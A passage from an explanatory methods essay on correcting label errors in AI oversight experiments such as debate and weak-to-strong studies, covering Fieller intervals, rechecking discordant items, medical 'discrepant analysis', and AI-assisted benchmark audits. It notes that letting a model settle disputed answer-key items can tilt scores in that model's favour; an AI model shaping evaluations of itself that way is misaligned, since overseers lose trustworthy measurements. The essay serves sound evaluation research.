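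The middle 95% of the resampled ratios gives a good interval if the gap is large. If some draws put the gap close to zero, the ratio jumps between very large positive and negative values, and the interval can be meaningless. Li had a similar problem when dividing by J. In 24.6% of the resampled datasets, at least one estimated J was zero or negative. Li dropped those draws and warned that the interval from the remaining draws was valid only conditional on the correction being calculable.

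Fieller's method, a standard interval for ratios, avoids the division. For each possible PGR, *r*, calculate

corrected gain − *r* × corrected gap.

If *r* is the true PGR, the expected value of this quantity is about zero. The 95% interval consists of every *r* for which the quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The standard error is calculated from the resampled gains and gaps and accounts for their correlation.

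Suppose the corrected gain is 0.114 and the corrected gap is 0.174, each with a standard error of 0.025, and the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5. Fieller's interval for PGR then runs from 0.41 to 0.93. If the gain is 0.02 and the gap is 0.04, with the same standard errors and correlation, the ratio is 0.5 but the interval includes every number, because the data are consistent with a gap of zero. The interval has two finite ends only if the corrected gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

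Correction makes this condition harder to meet, because a few hundred trusted labels leave much more uncertainty than thousands of recorded ones. With a standard error of 0.025, the corrected gap must exceed 4.9 points for the PGR to have a finite confidence interval. The extreme PGRs that Le and colleagues reported came from gaps below 0.3 points. For gaps that small, no realistic number of trusted labels would produce a useful PGR, so the corrected gain is the better figure to report.

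## Which labels should be rechecked, and by whom?

Statistical correction relies on trusted labels for a random sample of items. Experimenters who can choose which items to recheck often need far fewer labels, but the best items to recheck depend on the quantity they want to estimate.

### A gain needs only the discordant items

When two arms give the same answer on an item, that item adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy, whatever its true label. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) traces this observation to a 1947 paper by McNemar and uses it to test whether an updated model is worse than the old version. The two versions usually agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs, so labeling those inputs would be wasted effort.

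Suppose a study has 1,000 two-option items, and the method and its baseline disagree on 120 of them. According to the recorded labels, the method is right on 66 of these and the baseline on 54, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. Experts recheck the 120 and find 20 wrong labels, 16 of them on items where the baseline had been marked correct. With the corrected labels, the method is right on 78 and the baseline on 42, so the gain is 3.6 points. The experts didn't recheck the other 880 items, but correcting any of those labels would change both accuracies by the same amount.

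If the experts had instead rechecked 120 items at random and used only those, about 14 would have been discordant, and the gain would have had a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 1.1. They would have had to recheck all 1,000 items to match the precision of the targeted recheck. Even rechecking a random half of the discordant items gives a standard error of only 1.5 points. Balachandran proves that labelling only disagreements reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly one over the disagreement rate, or about eight here. In replayed model updates that needed labels, the median was 327 labels when only disagreements were labelled and 2,906 when inputs were labelled at random.

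If the new labels are right, the worst-case bias of 2*e* disappears. If the experts mislabel 5% of the discordant items, at the same rate whichever arm is right, the measured gain shrinks by a tenth.

Rechecking only the items where the two arms' answers differ requires both arms to have answered the same items. In the human experiment by Carro and colleagues, the same judges answered before and after the debate, and 23 of the 92 changed their answers. Rechecking the pairs of claims those 23 saw, at most 23 pairs, would remove label error from the measured gain. Bowman and colleagues gave assisted and unaided people different questions, so they would have to recheck both sets or a random sample of each.

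Scoring must also depend only on the answer, not on how it is written. An answer checker may accept one form of an expression and reject an equivalent one, which makes two arms appear to differ when their answers agree. For a similar reason, Balachandran excludes open-ended responses scored by a judge.

For some metrics, such as F1, rechecking only the items on which two classifiers disagree may not show which one scores higher. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. The classifiers disagree on three items, which the first calls positive and the second negative. Only one of the three is positive, so the second classifier is more accurate. They agree on the other seven, calling three positive and four negative. If the three remaining positives are the ones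 both classifiers called positive, the F1 scores are 0.80 for the first classifier and 0.86 for the second. If they are among the four that both called negative, the scores are 0.20 and 0, and the first classifier ranks higher.

Macro-F1, the metric that Elasky and colleagues use, is higher for the second classifier in both cases, but by 9 points in one and 3 in the other. A study that reports macro-F1 should therefore recheck some agreed items too. This can require few extra labels. In batches of 500 items, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues used about 55 labels for the disagreements. With a good choice of agreed items, they needed 20 more to pick a classifier whose ordinary F1 was at most one point below the other's. Balanced accuracy requires only one extra number, the share of items that are truly positive.

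### PGR and accuracy levels

PGR compares three models, so items on which all three agree add nothing to its numerator or denominator. The items to recheck are those on which at least two models disagree.

Suppose the baseline in the 1,000-item study is a weak supervisor and the method is its student. A ceiling model agrees with one or the other on each of the 120 discordant items and disagrees with both on another 90. Under the recorded labels, the ceiling model is correct on 70 of those 90, partly because it has learned the answer key's errors, and it scores 7.0 points above the weak supervisor. The student's measured gain is 1.2 points, so the PGR is 1.2/7.0 = 0.17. Rechecking only the 120 items raises the gain to 3.6 points and the gap to 9.0, for a PGR of 0.40. When the experts also recheck the 90, they find that the ceiling model was right on only 55, which lowers the gap to 6.0 points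 and raises the PGR to 0.60.

Estimating an arm's accuracy requires a random sample that includes items on which the method and baseline agree. Suppose that 40 of 880 such items are mislabelled, and that both arms match the wrong label on 30 of these. A random 200 of the 880 would contain about nine wrong labels, and checking them would show that each arm's measured accuracy is about 2 points too high, with a standard error of 1.2 points. PPI++ can combine such a sample with the recorded labels. A detector like Land and Bikel's finds more errors per item checked, but the items it flags are not a random sample, so they cannot be used this way on their own.

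### Rechecking only what one model disputes

Auditors often run a strong model and recheck the items where its answer differs from the answer key. This finds many errors with little effort, but it misses every wrong label that matches the model's answer. If the model is part of one arm of the comparison, the recheck corrects the label errors that lowered that arm's score but leaves those that raised it.

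The next table shows several rules applied to the same study. Of the 880 items on which the arms agree, both match the recorded label on 800 and contradict it on 80.

| Items rechecked | Number | Method | Baseline | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.6% | 85.4% | 1.2 |
| Method and baseline differ | 120 | 87.8% | 84.2% | 3.6 |
| Method contradicts the key | 134 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 4.4 |
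| Baseline contradicts the key | 146 | 87.2% | 86.8% | 0.4 |
| Either contradicts the key | 200 | 88.8% | 85.2% | 3.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 85.8% | 82.2% | 3.6 |

The measured gain depends on which labels are rechecked, even though every correction in the table is right. It is 4.4 points when only the items where the method disagrees with the key are rechecked, and 0.4 when only the items where the baseline disagrees are. Rechecking every item where either arm disagrees with the key gives the right gain, because when the arms' answers differ, at least one of them disagrees with the key. But both accuracies come out 3 points too high, because the 30 items on which both arms make the same error as the key are never rechecked.

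Vendrow and colleagues used this last rule with a panel of models, which is fair to the models on the panel. A model tested later on the cleaned dataset can still be marked wrong for a correct answer if every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer as the key.

Medical researchers argued about this practice in the 1990s under the name *discrepant analysis*. New DNA-based tests for chlamydia seemed to detect infections that cell culture, the reference method, missed. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes how laboratories ran further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, reclassified the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that this biases the estimates upward even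 if the further test is perfect.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates the bias with 220 hypothetical patients. A new test and an old one disagree on nine patients, and a perfect third test supports the new one on eight of them. If an investigator changes the old test's results for those nine to match the third test and leaves the other 211 unchanged, the new and old tests agree on 99.5% of patients. But the new test is right about only 212 patients, or 96.4%, because both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 on whom they agree. The FDA points out that tossing a coin instead of running the third test would also improve the apparent agreement, because the changes can only turn disagreements into agreements.

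Yet the same nine retests give the exact difference in accuracy between the two tests, (8 − 1)/220 = 3.2 points, which matches 96.4% minus the old test's 93.2%. FDA warns that resolving discrepancies shows which test is right more often but not by how much, which is true for relative measures. The new test makes 8 errors in total and the old one 15, a cut of 47%. Counting only the patients on whom the tests disagree gives 1 error against 8, which would suggest a cut of 88%.

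Ratios between two tests' true-positive rates, and between their false-positive rates, are easier to get. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) shows that these ratios are unbiased if everyone who is positive on either test is checked. Similarly, an experimenter who rechecks every solution that a judge accepted in either arm can estimate the fraction by which debate reduced wrong acceptances.

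Defenders of discrepant analysis argued that using culture alone was often worse. Green and colleagues found that under realistic conditions the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from treating culture results as the truth. They conceded that the sensitivity estimates depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives. Hadgu disputed the claim about specificity and also argued on principle, in *Discrepant analysis* (2001), that a new test should have no part in deciding who is really infected.

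Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) showed in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that retesting only the cases where two tests disagree always raises the estimates, but that either the original or the revised estimates can be closer to the truth. They proposed also retesting a random sample of the cases where the tests agree. In a hypothetical study of 3,000 specimens, retesting 200 from each of the four combinations of the two tests' results (800 in total) measured sensitivity as precisely as retesting 1,450 chosen without regard to those results.

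The same holds for an answer key cleaned with one model's help. It may well give a better estimate of that model's accuracy than the original key, but it is a poor basis for comparing that model with another.

### The Leipzig corrections

Models now also help experts audit questions that few people could check alone. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in April and May 2026. An AI review flagged 16 possible problems. After consulting the question writers, the organisers revised 12 question statements, mostly in minor ways, and removed three questions.

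Errors found while models were taking the test led to four more corrections, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given and one to a different answer. The published scores include these corrections. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 questions in the stage where it had three attempts at each, and at most three of those can be due to the corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, the other model in that stage, solved 56, so the corrections hardly affect that comparison. They could affect a closer one, such as the one in September 2026, when GPT-6 Sol solved 86 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. If GPT-6 Sol tends to repeat the mistakes of GPT-5.5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, a single wrong correction could account for its lead.

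Nothing suggests that any of the three corrections was wrong. The authors made the decisions, and the fourth case shows that they did not simply adopt the model's answer. But the process could correct the key in a model's favour much more easily than against it. The final review covered only questions that no model had solved, so it would not have caught a wrong key that some model had matched. During submission, two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged whether answers matched the key. A question could enter the set only if at most three of five models answered it correctly, and a wrong key makes a question more likely to meet that condition.

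AI-assisted review still greatly increases coverage. In FrontierMath, it exposed far more errors than human second reviews had suggested. Giving up such audits to avoid dependence on models would leave many more wrong labels in place. In an oversight experiment, it is better to let models search widely for errors but not settle disputed items that affect their own results.

The checker should work blind, answering the question before seeing the competing answers. Those answers should then appear in random order, with no indication of which one is recorded as correct or which arm gave each. Some undisputed items should be mixed in, since a checker who sees only disputed items will expect the key to be wrong. The checker should not read the debate, because a persuasive transcript could mislead an expert just as it misled the judge, and the recheck would then confirm the judge's mistake.

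Even a few biased decisions matter when there are only 120 discordant items. A checker who wrongly sides with the method on six of them adds 1.2 points to the measured gain, which is a third of the true gain in the example. Using a checker model from a developer with no model in either arm reduces this risk, but models from different companies also share errors. People should therefore decide the items on which the checkers disagree and a sample of those on which they agree. *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002), a set of guidelines from the US public health agency CDC, similarly advises that laboratories whose new test performs differently from the old one could send specimens to an outside laboratory for blind testing against an independent standard.

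### Other sources of ground truth

Experimenters can avoid some relabelling by choosing tasks whose answers are easier to verify. A computer can run programs against tests, but the tests may be wrong, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Adding more tests catches wrong programs that had passed, but a correct program that fails a faulty test is still marked wrong. Someone still has to compare the tests with the instructions, starting with the tests for programs on which the two arms' judges differ.

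Correctness labels are less likely to be wrong for puzzles with one exact solution. A computer can compare two grids without deciding whether different expressions are equal, and a program that generates logic puzzles from formal rules also generates the answers. But these puzzles are less realistic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that synthetic tasks and grade-school mathematics are unrepresentative of the difficult problems for which people will need help overseeing AI.

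Their alternative is five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Each has long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific errors they contain. Some of the flawed solutions contain errors that models were prompted to insert, which people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. An inserted error makes the label easier to verify, because the expert knows where to look and only has to confirm that the change breaks the argument.

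These annotations also show whether a critic found the real error, which a correct-or-incorrect label cannot. Suppose a judge rejects a flawed proof because the critic attacked a sound step. Ordinary scoring marks the judge correct, even though the critic missed the real error. Recchia and colleagues want to know whether debaters rely more on false but plausible arguments as problems get harder, which judge accuracy alone cannot reveal. However, expert annotations are expensive, and experts can miss errors too.

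A formally checked proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies every step. This nearly eliminates errors in the reasoning, but the formal statement must still mean the same as the original question. A correct proof that (4 + 1) × 30 = 150 doesn't establish that Marin and Nancy eat 150 apples. Conventions can cause subtler mismatches. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formal statement can be provable when the intended one is false. A recheck can therefore concentrate on the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The label also covers only the theorem, so if the judge in an experiment read an informal argument for it, that argument may still contain a mistake.

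### What a study should report

A few numbers let readers judge how much label errors matter:

- **The discordant items:** how many there are, and how they split between the arms under the recorded labels and after rechecking.
- **The agreed items:** how many the experimenters rechecked at random, how many labels were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones the arms had matched.
- **The checkers:** who they were, whether they were blinded, and whether any model in the experiment helped to choose or decide the items.
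- **For PGR:** the three accuracies and the gap, before and after rechecking.

For the 1,000-item study, the first two entries would read: "120 discordant items, split 66 to 54 in the method's favor by the recorded labels and 78 to 42 after rechecking; 200 agreed items rechecked, 9 labels wrong, 7 of them matched by both arms." A reader can use these counts to calculate the corrected gain and estimate the accuracy of each arm.

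Experimenters should publish the original result as well as the corrected one. For diagnostic tests, the FDA recommends reporting the original table of results, listing any retests separately, and leaving out any table that was revised only where the tests disagreed. If the only available checker is fallible, it is better to report its verdicts as a second opinion than to change the answer key to match them. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, for example, researchers used a third test to check 86 results on which a new test and its comparator disagreed. The third test agreed with the new test in 55 cases and with the comparator in 31. The researchers published these counts but reclassified nothing, because the third test could also be wrong.
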